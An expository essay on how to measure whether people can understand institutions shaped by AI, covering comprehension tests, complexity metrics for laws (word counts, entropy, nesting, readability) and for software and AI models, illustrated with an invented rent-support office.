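# Measuring whether people can understand institutions shaped by AI

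## What it means for people to understand an institution

Courts, benefit offices, regulators and companies make many of their decisions through a mixture of written rules, software, AI models and staff. An *institutional system* is everything that together produces an institution's decisions. Whether people can understand such a system was a question in law and public administration long before AI, but it has become harder now that AI can help draft the rules, write the software and sort the cases. Lawyers, software engineers, psychologists and researchers in explainable AI (the field that tries to make AI systems understandable) have each worked on part of this question.

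In an invented example, a city runs a rent-support office. Under its written rules, a household qualifies if its average income over the last three months is below a limit ($2,400 a month for two people) and it has lived in the city for six months. People who have just left a shelter are exempt from the residence condition. The office pays whatever part of the rent exceeds 30 percent of income, up to $400 a month. A couple that earned $1,700, $2,000 and $2,300 over the three months and pays $900 in rent has an average income of $2,000 and receives $300. A program reads the application form and does this arithmetic. An AI model, which a vendor trained on past claims, then scores each claim from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to contain an error. Claims that score below 70 go straight to payment or refusal. A human reviewer has to look at claims that score 70 or above before the office pays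 or refuses them.

### Understanding by whom, and for what

Whether an office is understandable depends on who needs to understand it and for what purpose. *Comprehensibility* is the degree to which a stated group of people can understand a system well enough to do a stated task, with a stated amount of time and help.

The definition widens one that Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, wrote for logic programs, which are sets of formal rules from which a computer can draw conclusions. They define a program's comprehensibility to a population as the average accuracy with which its members classify new cases after briefly studying the program, which they can no longer see. They took the idea from the reading tests that schools give children. Their notation, C(S, P), includes only the population S and the program P. The task (classifying new cases) and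 the conditions (brief study, no second look) matter just as much but appear only in the wording of the definition. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) includes the task in its definition, under which one model is more comprehensible than another for a given task if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases.

Trials by Muggleton and colleagues show how much understanding depends on the group tested. Their four programs described family relations, such as grandparent and ancestor, under a meaningless label, and each came with seven questions. In a pilot, 13 of 16 computing students at Imperial College London, all with a strong background in logic programming, solved each question correctly. The main study used 78 cognitive science students at Osnabrück who had passed at least one course in the same programming language. They averaged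 about 4.2 out of 7 on the ancestor program (calculated from the published group means). Both groups saw the same programs, but the pilot ran on paper and the main study online, which may also explain part of the gap.

In the rent-support office the groups differ more than two classes of students do, and so do their tasks.

| Person | What they need to be able to do | Typical time and help |
|---|---|---|
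| Claimant | Judge whether to apply, foresee the rough amount, recognise a wrong refusal and contest it | An evening, a leaflet, perhaps an advice charity |
| Caseworker | Foresee which claims will go to review, notice a wrong result, give the claimant a reason | Minutes per claim, the rule book, colleagues |
| Programmer | Trace a wrong payment to its cause, change one rule without breaking another | Days, the source code, a test system |
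| Director | Know how often the office errs and against whom, decide when to switch the AI score off | Weeks, reports from staff and the vendor |
| Legislator | Foresee who gains and loses from an amendment, judge whether the office carries out the law | A few hours between other bills, a briefing |

A programmer who can trace every line of code may not know how many seasonal workers the income rule excludes, and the director can run the office well without reading any code. The legislator's row is probably the hardest to satisfy. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), an article on AI and government oversight, describes how overseers police procedure when they lack the time and expertise to judge the substance of complex government. A legislator in that position can check that the office held a consultation on its new rules and still not know whether the right people get the money.

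### Available information, felt understanding and tested understanding

*Transparency* is the availability of information about a system, whether or not anyone understands it. The office could publish its rules, its source code and the vendor's description of the model without any claimant understanding more than before. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) illustrates the difference with an object falling from a table. Observers can all see it fall, but how well they understand the event depends on how much physics they know.

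*Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) examines proposals to write laws in a formal language precise enough to govern software. Such a text is unambiguous, but citizens and officials without a fair education in mathematical notation cannot follow it. One remedy the paper considers is public certification, in which the state uses the formal text to vouch for the software. Citizens could then know what to expect from the program, but they would have to trust the certifier about how it works.

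*Perceived understanding* is how well people say they understand a system. *Measured understanding* is their score on a *comprehension test*, a set of tasks scored against correct answers. Many papers call these subjective and objective understanding. Asking people how well they understand a system is easier than testing them, but their answers often can't replace test scores. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites findings that students in active classes learn more yet rate their learning lower, and that experienced software developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In the research that *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) reviews, self-rated knowledge of AI often correlates weakly or not at all with tested knowledge.

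One exception is *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of people writing code with AI help, in which participants' ratings of how well they understood their code correlated with their scores on questions about it. This may be because they had just worked on that code and were rating one specific thing. A claimant who deals with the office once a year has had no such practice. The correlation would also be the same if everyone overrated themselves by the same amount, so it cannot show that a given level of confidence is justified. Perceived understanding is still worth recording separately. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) argues that it can reveal obstacles to trust that would otherwise stay hidden. For example, a caseworker who predicts the AI score well but feels that she doesn't understand it may ignore it when she shouldn't.

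### Prediction, mechanism and the team

After two years on the job, a caseworker can tell which claims will score above 70. For example, claims from self-employed applicants with two recent addresses nearly always do. She has *predictive understanding*, the ability to predict what a system will do in a new case, whether or not she knows how it works inside. Her *mental model*, the internal picture she uses to predict and explain the system, may contain nothing about how the vendor trained the scoring model. The vendor's engineer can describe the training in detail but would have to run the scoring model to find out what it does with a particular claim.

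*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), which studies social media feeds, distinguishes what is complex for a computer to execute from what is complex for a person to understand, and reports that people can predict some complex algorithms accurately. Prediction may be all a caseworker needs to plan her week, but a claimant who wants to appeal needs more, because having expected a refusal is not a ground of appeal. Working through a procedure correctly does not guarantee understanding either, as *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* points out. A new clerk could follow the rule book step by step, arrive at $300, and not know why the office averages three months of income.

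*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines a member of a target group as understanding something if and only if they have one or more of a range of abilities, from recognising what a piece of information means to designing it. Taken literally, this definition is easy to meet, since a claimant who can read her refusal letter would meet it. It becomes useful once someone specifies which ability the task requires.

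Abilities can also belong to a group. Stuart, in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, treats understanding as skill at particular tasks, which individuals or communities can increase. Suppose a woman who left a shelter four months ago applies to the office and leaves the address history blank, as the rules allow. The program accepts the claim. The model, trained on past claims in which blank fields often went with errors, scores it at 82, and the claim waits three weeks for review. The caseworker knows the shelter exemption, the programmer knows that the form passes blank fields to the model, and the vendor knows how the model treats them. Together they can explain the delay, but none of them could alone. Averaging their individual test scores would understate what they can work out together, while a team score would not show that the team could no longer explain the delay if the programmer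 resigned. Anyone reporting a result has to state whether they measured the individuals or the team.

### From complicated law to lost influence

Understanding institutions became a measurement question when researchers began to ask whether human influence over them is shrinking, and how anyone would notice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state that can happen without any AI seizing power. As AI takes over work that people used to do, these systems depend less on people and have less incentive to serve them. Because there may be no single event to react to, the paper calls for ways to detect and quantify the loss. Its political indicators include the complexity of legislation "as a proxy for human comprehensibility", meaning a measurable stand-in for how well people can understand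 the law.

The suggestion takes up half a line and comes without a formula or a threshold, so it would be unfair to treat it as a finished method. The reasoning behind it stands elsewhere in the paper. If AI systems come to dominate the drafting and interpretation of law, they might produce rules that suit machines better than readers. Citizens would then live under rules that they cannot navigate without AI assistance, and would lose the ability to take part in the legal system as autonomous agents. As an inference from a number to a conclusion, this needs four steps:

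1. A rise in the computed complexity of legal texts means that the system has become more complicated to deal with.
2. When it becomes more complicated, the people who deal with it understand it less well for the tasks they have.
3. When they understand it less well, they contest, correct or vote on its decisions less effectively.
4. When that happens, people have lost influence over the institution.

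None of these is true by definition. A text measure covers only the text, so if the city moves ten conditions out of the rule book and into the program, the rule book gets simpler even though the office does not. The trials of Muggleton and colleagues, which measured textual complexity by counting the symbols in a program, gave only faint support to the idea that greater complexity lowers understanding. The ancestor program, which is short but refers back to itself, had the lowest scores of the four, though every participant saw it last, so fatigue may have contributed. Shortening the great-grandparent program with a helper definition produced a gain in only one reported condition, and that gain was marginal (p = 0.09). The programs were tiny and the readers were students. Results might differ for statutes, but that would have to be shown.

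Whether people who understand an institution less can also do less about it depends on what help they have, and the sources disagree about help from AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* argues that AI, "done right", could let officials, legislators and the public judge material that would otherwise take them a large investment of time to comprehend. It also warns of risks, including manipulation and unequal access to the tools. Kulveit and colleagues would count the dependence on AI as part of the loss. Both could be right about the same claimant, because her *aided score*, measured with documents, colleagues or AI assistance at hand, may rise while her *unaided score* falls. If researchers record only one of these scores, their choice of method decides the dispute. Muggleton and colleagues found that participants could not work out a relation from examples, but could classify new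 cases correctly when given a rule that a machine had learned. However, a follow-up, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), found that explanations from language models did not yet suffice to teach people the strategy it tested.

Evidence from the European Union suggests that more complex law does not always mean lost influence. In *Complex laws are the price of inclusive democracy*, the political scientist Steffen Hurka measured the diversity of vocabulary and the reading difficulty of 1,771 legislative proposals that the European Commission adopted between 1993 and 2021. The Commission wrote more complex proposals where the European Parliament could veto and amend them, and also where its own members disagreed. Complexity can therefore result from bargaining among many parties who all have influence, and an index that treated every increase in complexity as a loss of influence would misclassify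 such cases. However, Hurka did not test whether anyone understood the proposals, and a clause that gives a parliament with a veto more influence can reduce the influence of a tenant who receives a letter. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Write Complex Laws* predicts a similar shift between branches of government, in which AI will help US legislators write more intricate laws that leave the executive less discretion.

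People can also lose influence while the law stays simple. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, a state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes or their service in the army and police has less reason to listen to them, and it could rule them through very short statutes. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online forum post, suggests a more direct sign of disempowerment than text complexity or the amount of AI in use: whether people have become less able to predict important features of a system's behaviour. Someone who receives a remote control for the universe without being told what the buttons do has not gained much power. Checking whether people's ability to predict has declined means asking them questions.

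### Reliability, validity and two families of measures

A measure is *reliable* if it gives consistent results. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems in which people and AI work together, divides reliability into whether results stay the same over time, whether different versions of the measure agree, and whether its parts measure the same concept. If the office tests its caseworkers twice, a week apart, and their ranking reverses although nobody has learned or forgotten anything, the test is unreliable.

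*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) defines *validity* as the extent to which a procedure measures what it purports to measure. A count of the words in the rent rules is almost perfectly reliable, but that doesn't show that it measures comprehensibility. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists several kinds of evidence that can help establish validity. A caseworker test should cover everything that matters for the job, including the AI score as well as the income limits. Its results should agree with other measures of the same thing and predict something observable, such as which caseworkers catch wrong decisions. The list also includes the consequences of using the measure. If the city rewards the office for a short rule book, the office will probably move conditions out of the rules and into the code.

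*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can raise test scores by making answers longer or superficially more fluent, without improving the human skill being tested. A caseworker who takes a written test with a chatbot's help may explain the residence rule very well on paper but be unable to explain it at the counter.

The available measures fall into two families. One is the *complexity metric*, a number that someone computes from the system itself, such as its length, branching or cross-references, without testing anyone. For example, *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) scored 1,660 Greek laws by their hedging phrases ("notwithstanding", "subject to") and their references to other statutes. It found that laws whose text invoked simplification clustered in the upper half of the complexity scale. The method could cover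 so many laws because it did not involve readers, but for the same reason its scores do not show whether a tenant, or even a tax lawyer, could follow any of them.

The other family gets its data from people. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) distinguishes questions about facts, questions that ask people to predict the system's behaviour, and questions that ask them to explain it in their own words. It uses a purpose-built test because no validated one existed for people's mental models of fairness metrics. The rent-support office would also have to develop its own test, since the questions must fit its rules, program and people. Each round of testing takes staff time, and the results hold only for the group and task tested. Testing also cannot show what the caseworkers who used the 1995 rule book understood at the time, though the book itself may still be in the archive.

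## Measuring the complexity of laws and written rules

A researcher can compare the complexity of the rent-support office's 1995 rule book with that of the current one by computing the same metrics for both. The usual metrics are length, vocabulary, word entropy, depth of nesting, cross-references and readability. Each measures a different feature of the text, so they can lead to different conclusions about whether a law has become more complex.

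### Length and vocabulary

The simplest measure is a word count. Bommarito and Katz (2010), in *A Mathematical Approach to the Study of the United States Code*, counted the words in the official compilation of US federal statutes, which was then divided by subject into 49 titles. The Code contained 22,823,405 words in October 2008, 23,919,248 in November 2009 and 24,224,985 in March 2010, an increase of about 6 percent in 17 months. Most of the growth came from new sections, since the average section lengthened only from 468 to 480 words. The office that compiles the Code updates it title by title and lags behind Congress, so part of a short-term increase may come from laws passed earlier.

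A longer legal code takes more time to read in full, but hardly anyone does that. Extra length can also make a rule easier to use. If the rent-support rules said only that the office helps households "in need", they would fit on one line, but no claimant could work out that she was due $300. Length also depends on the size of the society. *Scaling laws*, a study of US localities, found that the volume of municipal law rises with population, with an exponent of about 0.2. A city with ten times as many people would then have about 1.6 times as much law, and the difference would not be evidence of worse drafting. *A Multinetwork and Machine Learning Examination of Structure and Content* calls word counts "fairly primitive proxies" for the complexity of statutes.

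Researchers also differ over which words to count. *A Century of Evolution in the Complexity of the United States Legal Code* (Jeong, Holehouse and colleagues, 2025) includes the headings, historical notes and revision records that an earlier dataset left out. This material makes up about 54 percent of the words in an average title of the Code, so two careful teams can publish word counts for the same title in the same year that differ by a factor of more than two.

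Jeong and colleagues found that vocabulary, the number of different words in a text, grows in the titles of the Code roughly as the word count raised to a power that averages 0.47. With that exponent, a title that quadruples in length ends up with slightly less than twice as many different words. As almost any code grows, its vocabulary will rise and its ratio of different words to total words will fall, whether or not it becomes harder for readers to understand.

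A count of different words also doesn't measure how familiar the words are. *Lexical Complexity in US Statutes* (Hashimoto, Brown and Marshall, 2025) compared the Code with subtitles, news and academic articles, and found that the Code uses rarer words but a less varied vocabulary than any of them. The Code would therefore rank as the most complex of the four by word rarity, even though it would rank as the simplest by variety.

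### Word entropy

*Word entropy* measures how evenly a text spreads its words over its vocabulary. It applies a formula that the mathematician Claude Shannon devised for communication systems:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the text that consists of word i, and the sum runs over all the different words. The result is in bits. *Normalised entropy* divides H by the highest value it could have with V different words, which a text reaches by using all of them equally often:

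H(normalised) = H ÷ log₂ V

The eight-word text "No income, no rent; no rent, no support" uses "no" four times, "rent" twice, and "income" and "support" once each, so the words' shares of the text are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits. This is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a word drawn at random from the text, asking about the most common words first. The maximum entropy for four different words is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the normalised entropy is 1.75 / 2 = 0.875.

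| Text | Words | Different words | Entropy (bits) | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eight words | 8 | 4 | 1.75 | 0.875 |
| The same text ten times over | 80 | 4 | 1.75 | 0.875 |
| A text with word counts 8, 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 16 | 6 | 2.00 | 0.77 |

Repeating the text ten times multiplies its length by ten but leaves its entropy unchanged, because each word's share of the text stays the same. Legislatures usually lengthen laws by adding new material rather than just repeating text, and the new material brings in words that occur only a few times. The last row shows an example. Its length, vocabulary and entropy are all higher than in the first row, but its normalised entropy is lower, because the new rare words raise the maximum entropy (from 2 to 2.58 bits) by more than they raise the entropy itself.

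Bommarito and Katz calculated the entropy of each section of the United States Code and found an average of 5.89 bits in October 2008. By March 2010, more sections had between 6 and 8 bits. They argue that if each word stands for a distinct concept, a section with higher entropy covers more varied concepts and is harder to understand, all else being equal. They also warn against equating complexity with difficulty. The first two paragraphs of their own paper scored about 6.7 bits, well above the average section of the Code, but most people would rather read the paper than the Code.

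The entropy formula uses only word counts, so "the office pays the tenant" and "the tenant pays the office" get the same score. A drafter who calls the same flat a "dwelling", a "home" and a "residence" raises the score without adding a concept, though readers may well suspect that the words mean three different things. Repeating a text doesn't change its entropy, but longer laws still tend to score higher. *Measuring the Complexity of Dutch Legislation*, by van den Belt and Prakken, reports a correlation of 0.925 between entropy and the number of structural elements across 1,120 Dutch acts. Short texts can't score high, because 16 words allow at most 4 bits of entropy.

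### Nesting and cross-references

Legal codes have chapters, sections, subsections and smaller items, and a program can turn this outline into a tree. The depth of a provision is the number of steps from the top of the tree to that provision.

Suppose the rent-support rules have two sections. Section 1 contains (a) the income limit and (b) the residence condition, with the shelter exemption as item (i) under (b). Section 2 contains (a) the 30 percent rule and (b) the $400 cap. Counting the rule book itself, at depth 0, there are eight elements, with a mean depth of 13/8, or about 1.6, and a maximum of 3. Someone who reads a deep item has to keep in mind all the conditions above it.

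A drafter can lower the score by moving the shelter exemption into a new Section 3, which begins "Section 1(b) does not apply to". The mean depth falls to 11/8, or about 1.4. However, the rules now contain a cross-reference, and a woman who has just left a shelter and stops reading after Section 1 will conclude that she doesn't qualify. Van den Belt and Prakken argue more generally that a hierarchy can make the law easier to learn, because it gives readers an overview and makes an index possible. In their Dutch acts, mean depth correlated strongly with size (0.926), whereas earlier work on the US Code found at best a weak correlation. How much information depth adds to a word count therefore depends on how a country drafts its laws.

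Cross-references have a similar double effect. Each one can send the reader to another provision, but a single definition that twenty sections cite also replaces twenty copies of it. In the US Code, citations between sections rose 4.5 percent, from 82,208 to 85,921, over the 17 months that Bommarito and Katz studied. The number of words grew faster, so citations per thousand words fell slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55 (calculated from their totals).

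Results also depend on which units are compared and what counts as a link between them. *A Network Approach to the French System of Legal codes* (Boulet, Mazzega and Bourcier, 2011) linked two entire codes if either cited the other at least once. On average, a French code was linked to about 20 of the other 51, and getting from one code to another took 1.6 steps. But a tenant with a question about one article may not need to follow any of those links.

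Koniaris, Anagnostopoulos and Vassiliou (2015), in *Network Analysis in the Legal Domain*, found 998,595 links among 234,287 documents of European Union law, or about four per document. The number of links had grown faster than the number of documents. Plain citations made up 55 percent of the links, and most of the others recorded that one document amended another or served as its legal basis. A reader who misses an amendment may be reading a rule that no longer applies.

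In *Measuring Law Over Time*, Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues (2021) represent nesting and cross-references in one network. Every chapter, section or other element is a node. Some links run from an element to the parts it contains, and others run from a section to each section it cites. The researchers built these networks from the federal statutes and regulations of the United States and Germany for every year from 1998 to 2019, and tracked the number of words, elements and references. They also examined how the references are distributed, because this affects how much work it takes to use the law. The typical lookup is shorter when most sections cite nothing and a few contain most of the citations than when every section refers the reader to another.

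They found that regulations, the rules that executive agencies write, increasingly dominate US federal law, while statutes still dominate in Germany. A trend in the US Code alone therefore leaves out the part of federal law that has grown most in importance. The method also undercounts references, because it omits references to whole chapters, references to an act by its popular name, and terms that another provision defines. A reader of the rent rules needs the definition of "household" even if the text doesn't say where to find it.

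### Readability formulas

Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is from the length of its sentences and words. The Flesch-Kincaid grade expresses the result as a US school grade:

Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A 40-word sentence with 1.6 syllables per word scores 18.9 on the Flesch-Kincaid grade formula, which is postgraduate level. Splitting it into two 20-word sentences, without changing the words or anything else about the rule, lowers the grade by 0.39 × 20 = 7.8, to 11.1, which is high school level. The split could mislead hurried readers if it puts the residence condition in one sentence and its exemption in another that they skip. The formula also counts "lien" as an easy word because it has few syllables. Finding out whether shorter sentences help people understand legal text requires experiments with readers.

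Van den Belt and Prakken used a related formula, the Flesch reading ease score, which is meant to run from 0 to 100, with higher values for easier text. An act on the division of the Wadden Sea between provinces scored −58. Three of its sections are single sentences, which average 356 words. Among the measures they compared, reading ease had the advantage of being almost unrelated to an act's size (a correlation of −0.105). They consider this important because a legislator who wants to regulate a subject properly may be unable to make the law much shorter but can usually write shorter sentences.

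Plain drafting and brevity can also conflict. Australia rewrote its Social Security Act in 1991 to make it simpler for individuals, but van den Belt and Prakken report that the attempt had little success, partly because the new text was so long.

### Combining the measures

Each count covers only one feature, so Katz and Bommarito (2013) combined several into a composite measure in *Measuring the Complexity of the Law*. They start from "knowledge acquisition", the effort a person must make to learn what the law requires. According to van den Belt and Prakken, the method ranks every title of the Code on one measure each of structure, language and interdependence, then averages the three ranks. One version uses the number of structural elements, word entropy and "net flow", which is the number of citations a title makes to other titles minus the number it receives. Another corrects for size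 by using mean depth and net flow per section.

Outterson (2013) reports in *Empirical proof health law is complex* that the public health and welfare title of the US Code was the most complex. It contains Medicare, Medicaid and the Social Security Act. Tax law came second. Outterson adds that the data were from 2010, before the Affordable Care Act had entered the public health and welfare title.

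Most people would probably have guessed those two, which counts in the method's favour, but parts of the composite can give odd results. The General Administrative Law Act has the lowest net flow of any Dutch act (−3,111) because other acts cite it so often. On this measure it is the simplest act in the country, although users of many other acts have to know it. The ranking also depends on which measures go into the composite. Van den Belt and Prakken replaced entropy with reading ease in their size-corrected version, and none of the original five most complex acts stayed in the top five. The most complex act changed from the Code of Civil Procedure to an act on storage for the climate transition.

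They acknowledge that equal weights have no clear justification, and propose user studies to test whether the scores agree with people's performance. A composite of ranks also can't show whether a law is too complex, only whether it is more complex than another. Courts sometimes have to decide whether a law is too complex. Boulet and colleagues recount that France's Constitutional Council struck down an article on tax loopholes in the finance bill for 2006 because its complexity infringed citizens' rights.

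### A century of the United States Code

Jeong and colleagues assembled the longest record of the Code so far, from 1926 to 2023. The early editions existed only as scans, and the text extracted from them was full of recognition errors. The team corrected it with Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, which they instructed to fix typos and spacing and return only the corrected text. To check the method, they processed scans of the 1994 and 2000 editions in the same way and compared the word count of each title with that of the official digital text. The counts matched almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). The 1926 edition still contained too many errors after correction, so their trends begin in 1934.

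The total length of the Code rose steadily over that period. The paper plots the totals as a curve and puts the figures in the accompanying dataset, so Bommarito and Katz's counts of 22.8 to 24.2 million words are still the most convenient printed numbers, although they cover less of the text. References between titles became denser. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *New dataset reveals how US law has grown more complex*, the law on public health and welfare went from a fairly small and loosely connected part of the Code to one of the largest and most interconnected. Between 1994 and 2023, the years for which the team could reconstruct the Code's outline, most titles grew mainly in breadth, adding items at the same level.

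Normalised entropy, however, declined, so federal law has become more complex since 1934 by length but less complex by normalised entropy. Jeong and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that legal content is becoming standardised. They may be right, but some of the decline would probably appear in any growing text because, as the 16-word example shows, rare new words increase the vocabulary faster than they increase the entropy. Comparing samples of equal length from different years would separate the two explanations. The decline doesn't contradict Bommarito and Katz's finding that entropy rose between 2008 and 2010, because they measured entropy section by section and didn't normalise it.

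The choice of measure matters for the proposal by Kulveit and colleagues to track the complexity of legislation as a sign of lost human influence. For the same statutes, an index based on word counts would have shown almost ninety years of worsening, while one based on normalised entropy would have shown improvement. Length is probably the better measure of the burden on a lawyer who has to search a whole title, but neither measure is much use for estimating the burden on a tenant who needs only two sections of it.

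### Whether AI makes law more complex

Schneier on Security's *AI Will Write Complex Laws* argues from both demand and supply that AI will make laws more complex. On the demand side, legislators want detailed laws when they distrust the executive that will carry them out. The essay cites research on US bills enacted between 1993 and 2014, which found that significant laws were 65 percent more complex under divided government than under unified government. That research measured how precisely a law sets out the roles of agencies and officials, so the figure can't be converted into words or bits. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ended the Chevron doctrine, which had given agencies broad power to fill in the details of statutes. This puts pressure on Congress to write more of those details itself.

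Human drafters have trouble producing highly intricate bills. A language model can write about machinery for specialty crops as readily as about street lighting, and one legislative assistant can use it without any change in procedure. Whether this makes laws more complex depends largely on whether a shortage of drafting labour was limiting complexity. Lobbyists already offer legislators free text, so in some offices AI may replace lobbyists as the source of detailed clauses and leave laws about as complex as before.

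The same tools can also simplify laws. The essay's example is an insurance bill that repeats the same list of disasters many times but leaves one out once. Software can find the omission. Small mistakes like this can have large consequences, as in 2015, when a mistake in four words almost brought down the Affordable Care Act. AI can also find rules that no longer serve a purpose. In The Washington Post's *America Has 3 Billion Words of Legal Code Riddled with ‘Policy Sludge’* (2026), a team at Stanford University describes using AI to search federal, state and municipal law for obsolete requirements. One requires the Federal Reserve to report every year on a programme for dollar coins that the government stopped minting for circulation in 2011. Repealing such requirements would shorten the Code and save officials work, but it would not help a tenant, who never had to read them. Adding the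 missing disaster to the insurance bill would make it slightly longer but clearer.

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, considers a more distant possibility, in which AI agents that outperform people at most cognitive work also write, interpret and enforce the law. Kolt expects that legal doctrine could then become more centralised, more brittle and easier for AI agents to change. While people draft and apply statutes, somebody has to be able to read them, which limits the machine-friendly rules that Kulveit and colleagues warn of. Handing this work to AI agents would remove that limit. The scenario depends on systems that may never exist or that governments may refuse to put in charge. Text metrics might also fail to detect the loss of understanding, because a court could apply a statute of twenty plain words through reasoning that nobody can follow.

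Governments have used AI in lawmaking for several years, though much of the documented use is for revision and analysis. Ohio has used an AI tool to revise its state administrative law since 2020, and in 2024 the Office of the Clerk of the US House began using AI to speed up cost estimates and work out how bills relate to existing law. In January 2025 Schneier on Security described trials in both chambers of Congress and in legislatures elsewhere, some of which included drafting. A Brazilian municipality enacted the first known law written by AI in 2023. The essay gives no before-and-after complexity scores for any of these cases, so they don't show whether AI made the law more or less complex.

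The existing long-run data can't settle this either. Jeong and colleagues' dataset ends in 2023, so most of its trends are older than language models. Law was also growing for other reasons. An analysis on Katz and Bommarito's website attributes most of the recent growth of US and German federal law to the expansion of the welfare state. Researchers also can't easily tell which laws AI helped write, since even the legislators who passed the Brazilian law did not know that ChatGPT had written it. If legislatures disclosed their use of AI, researchers could compare AI-assisted bills with others on the same subject from the same session. They would need more than one metric, because a model that adds exceptions in very consistent wording could make a bill longer while lowering its normalised entropy.

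## Measuring the complexity of software, AI models and connected systems

The rent-support office can move conditions from its rule book into its program, so a researcher who wants to know whether the office has become more complex has to measure both. Software engineers have had metrics for program complexity since the 1970s. These work reasonably well for ordinary code, but they capture almost none of the complexity of an AI model that the code calls.

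### Counting branches

In the 1970s some companies tried to keep programs manageable by limiting their length, to 50 lines at IBM, for example. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, objected that 50 lines have room for 25 "if" statements in a row, which allow 33.5 million different routes through the program. He proposed measuring *cyclomatic complexity* instead, which is the number of paths in a basic set from which all the other routes can be put together:

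V = E − N + 2P

The formula applies to a diagram of the program. N is the number of nodes, which are blocks of code that run straight through. E is the number of edges, which are the possible steps from one block to another. P is the number of separate diagrams, which is 1 for a single routine and 3 for a main program with two subroutines.

Suppose the city adds an advance payment for tenants. The program pays it only if the household's income is below the limit, a child lives there, the tenant is over 65 and the office has approved an earlier claim. The diagram's seven nodes are the four checks, "pay", "refuse" and "end". It has ten edges, two from each check and one each from "pay" and "refuse" to "end". So V = 10 − 7 + 2 = 5. McCabe also proved that counting the conditions and adding one gives the same result, which here is 4 + 1 = 5.

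McCabe had programmers split up or rewrite any module that scored above 10, a limit he called "reasonable, but not magical". He made an exception for long lists of separate cases, such as a different income limit for each size of household. He also measured 24 subroutines from a graphics system and found ten with scores between 16 and 64. The project's members had ranked the subroutines by reliability, and their ranking closely matched his ranking by complexity. However, they had picked these subroutines because they were troublesome, and the paper gives no figure for how closely the two rankings matched.

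The score depends only on branching. Code that averages three months of income gets the same score whether it takes two lines or forty.

### Penalising nesting

Cognitive Complexity is a newer metric from SonarSource, a company that sells tools for checking code. In the company's white paper, *Cognitive Complexity*, Campbell (2021) argues that McCabe's number is excellent for estimating how hard code is to test but unsatisfactory for estimating how hard it is to maintain. The newer metric adds a point for each structure that interrupts straight reading, such as an "if" or a loop, and another point for each level deep that structure is nested inside others. A run of conditions joined by "and" adds one point in total.

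A programmer could write the rule for the advance payment in at least three ways:

| How the program tests the four conditions | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One "if" with the conditions joined by "and" | 5 | 2 |
| Four checks in a row, each of which refuses the claim if its condition fails | 5 | 4 |
| Four "if" statements, each inside the one before | 5 | 10 (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) |

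All three versions pay the same people. The differences in Cognitive Complexity may matter to a programmer editing the code, but not to a tenant who wants to know whether she qualifies. In *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*, a blog post for the company, Campbell says that the score correlates with the mental effort of understanding a function, a claim that only experiments with readers can test.

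### Adding the AI score

The city now adds a fifth check to the advance payment. If the AI model has scored the claim at 70 or above, the claim goes to a reviewer. The diagram gains two nodes (the new check and "review") and three edges, so V = 13 − 9 + 2 = 6. In the version with checks in a row, Cognitive Complexity rises from 4 to 5. Both scores would rise by the same amount if the new check tested the claim's arrival date instead of the AI model's score.

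The model adds so little because the program only calls it and reads the answer. Qt's *What is cyclomatic complexity*, a software vendor's guide, points out that McCabe's diagram leaves out calls between functions and that the number does not measure the complexity of the data.

Measuring the model's own code doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how the code is written. Suppose the vendor's model consists of 500 decision trees, each containing 31 yes-or-no questions about the claim. If an engineer wrote every question as an "if" statement, the cyclomatic complexity would be 500 × 31 + 1 = 15,501. In practice the engineer would probably store the trees as data and write a short loop to read them, which might have a complexity of 4. The two versions would give any claim the same score.

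### What can be counted in a model

Since the program's code reveals so little about the model, researchers can count features of the model itself.

| What to count | What the number tells a reader | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, the numbers that training sets | How large the model is | How the numbers combine, and how many of them affect the result |
| Input features, the facts about a claim that the model uses | What can influence the score | How much each fact counts, and what it may stand in for, as a postcode can for income |
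| Rules, if the model consists of them | How many statements there are to study | How long they are, how they overlap and how often each applies |
| Tree depth | The most questions one tree asks about a claim | How many branches and trees there are |
| Size of the smallest simple model that gives nearly the same outputs | How much someone would have to learn to predict most results | The claims on which the simple model is wrong |

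In the vendor's model, a tree of depth 5 asks only five questions about a claim, but 500 such trees ask 2,500.

Parameter counts are easy to compare when developers publish them, but a model's total and active parameters can differ widely. *Bridging Requirements and Architecture* (2026), a paper on software design, lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 at 397 billion parameters, of which only 17 billion are active at a time. It gives no figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 because the company has not disclosed one. A large model can also behave simply. If income decided nearly every outcome in its training data, a network with a million parameters might in effect apply a single income threshold.

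The last measure in the table would detect this. The city could run 10,000 past claims through the vendor's model and record which ones score 70 or above. An analyst would then fit a very small decision tree to those results, check it on claims left out of the fitting, and try larger trees until one agrees with the vendor's model often enough. Proving that no smaller tree would work is usually impractical, so the analyst would report the smallest one found. This method works even if the vendor discloses nothing about the model, as long as the city can submit claims to it.

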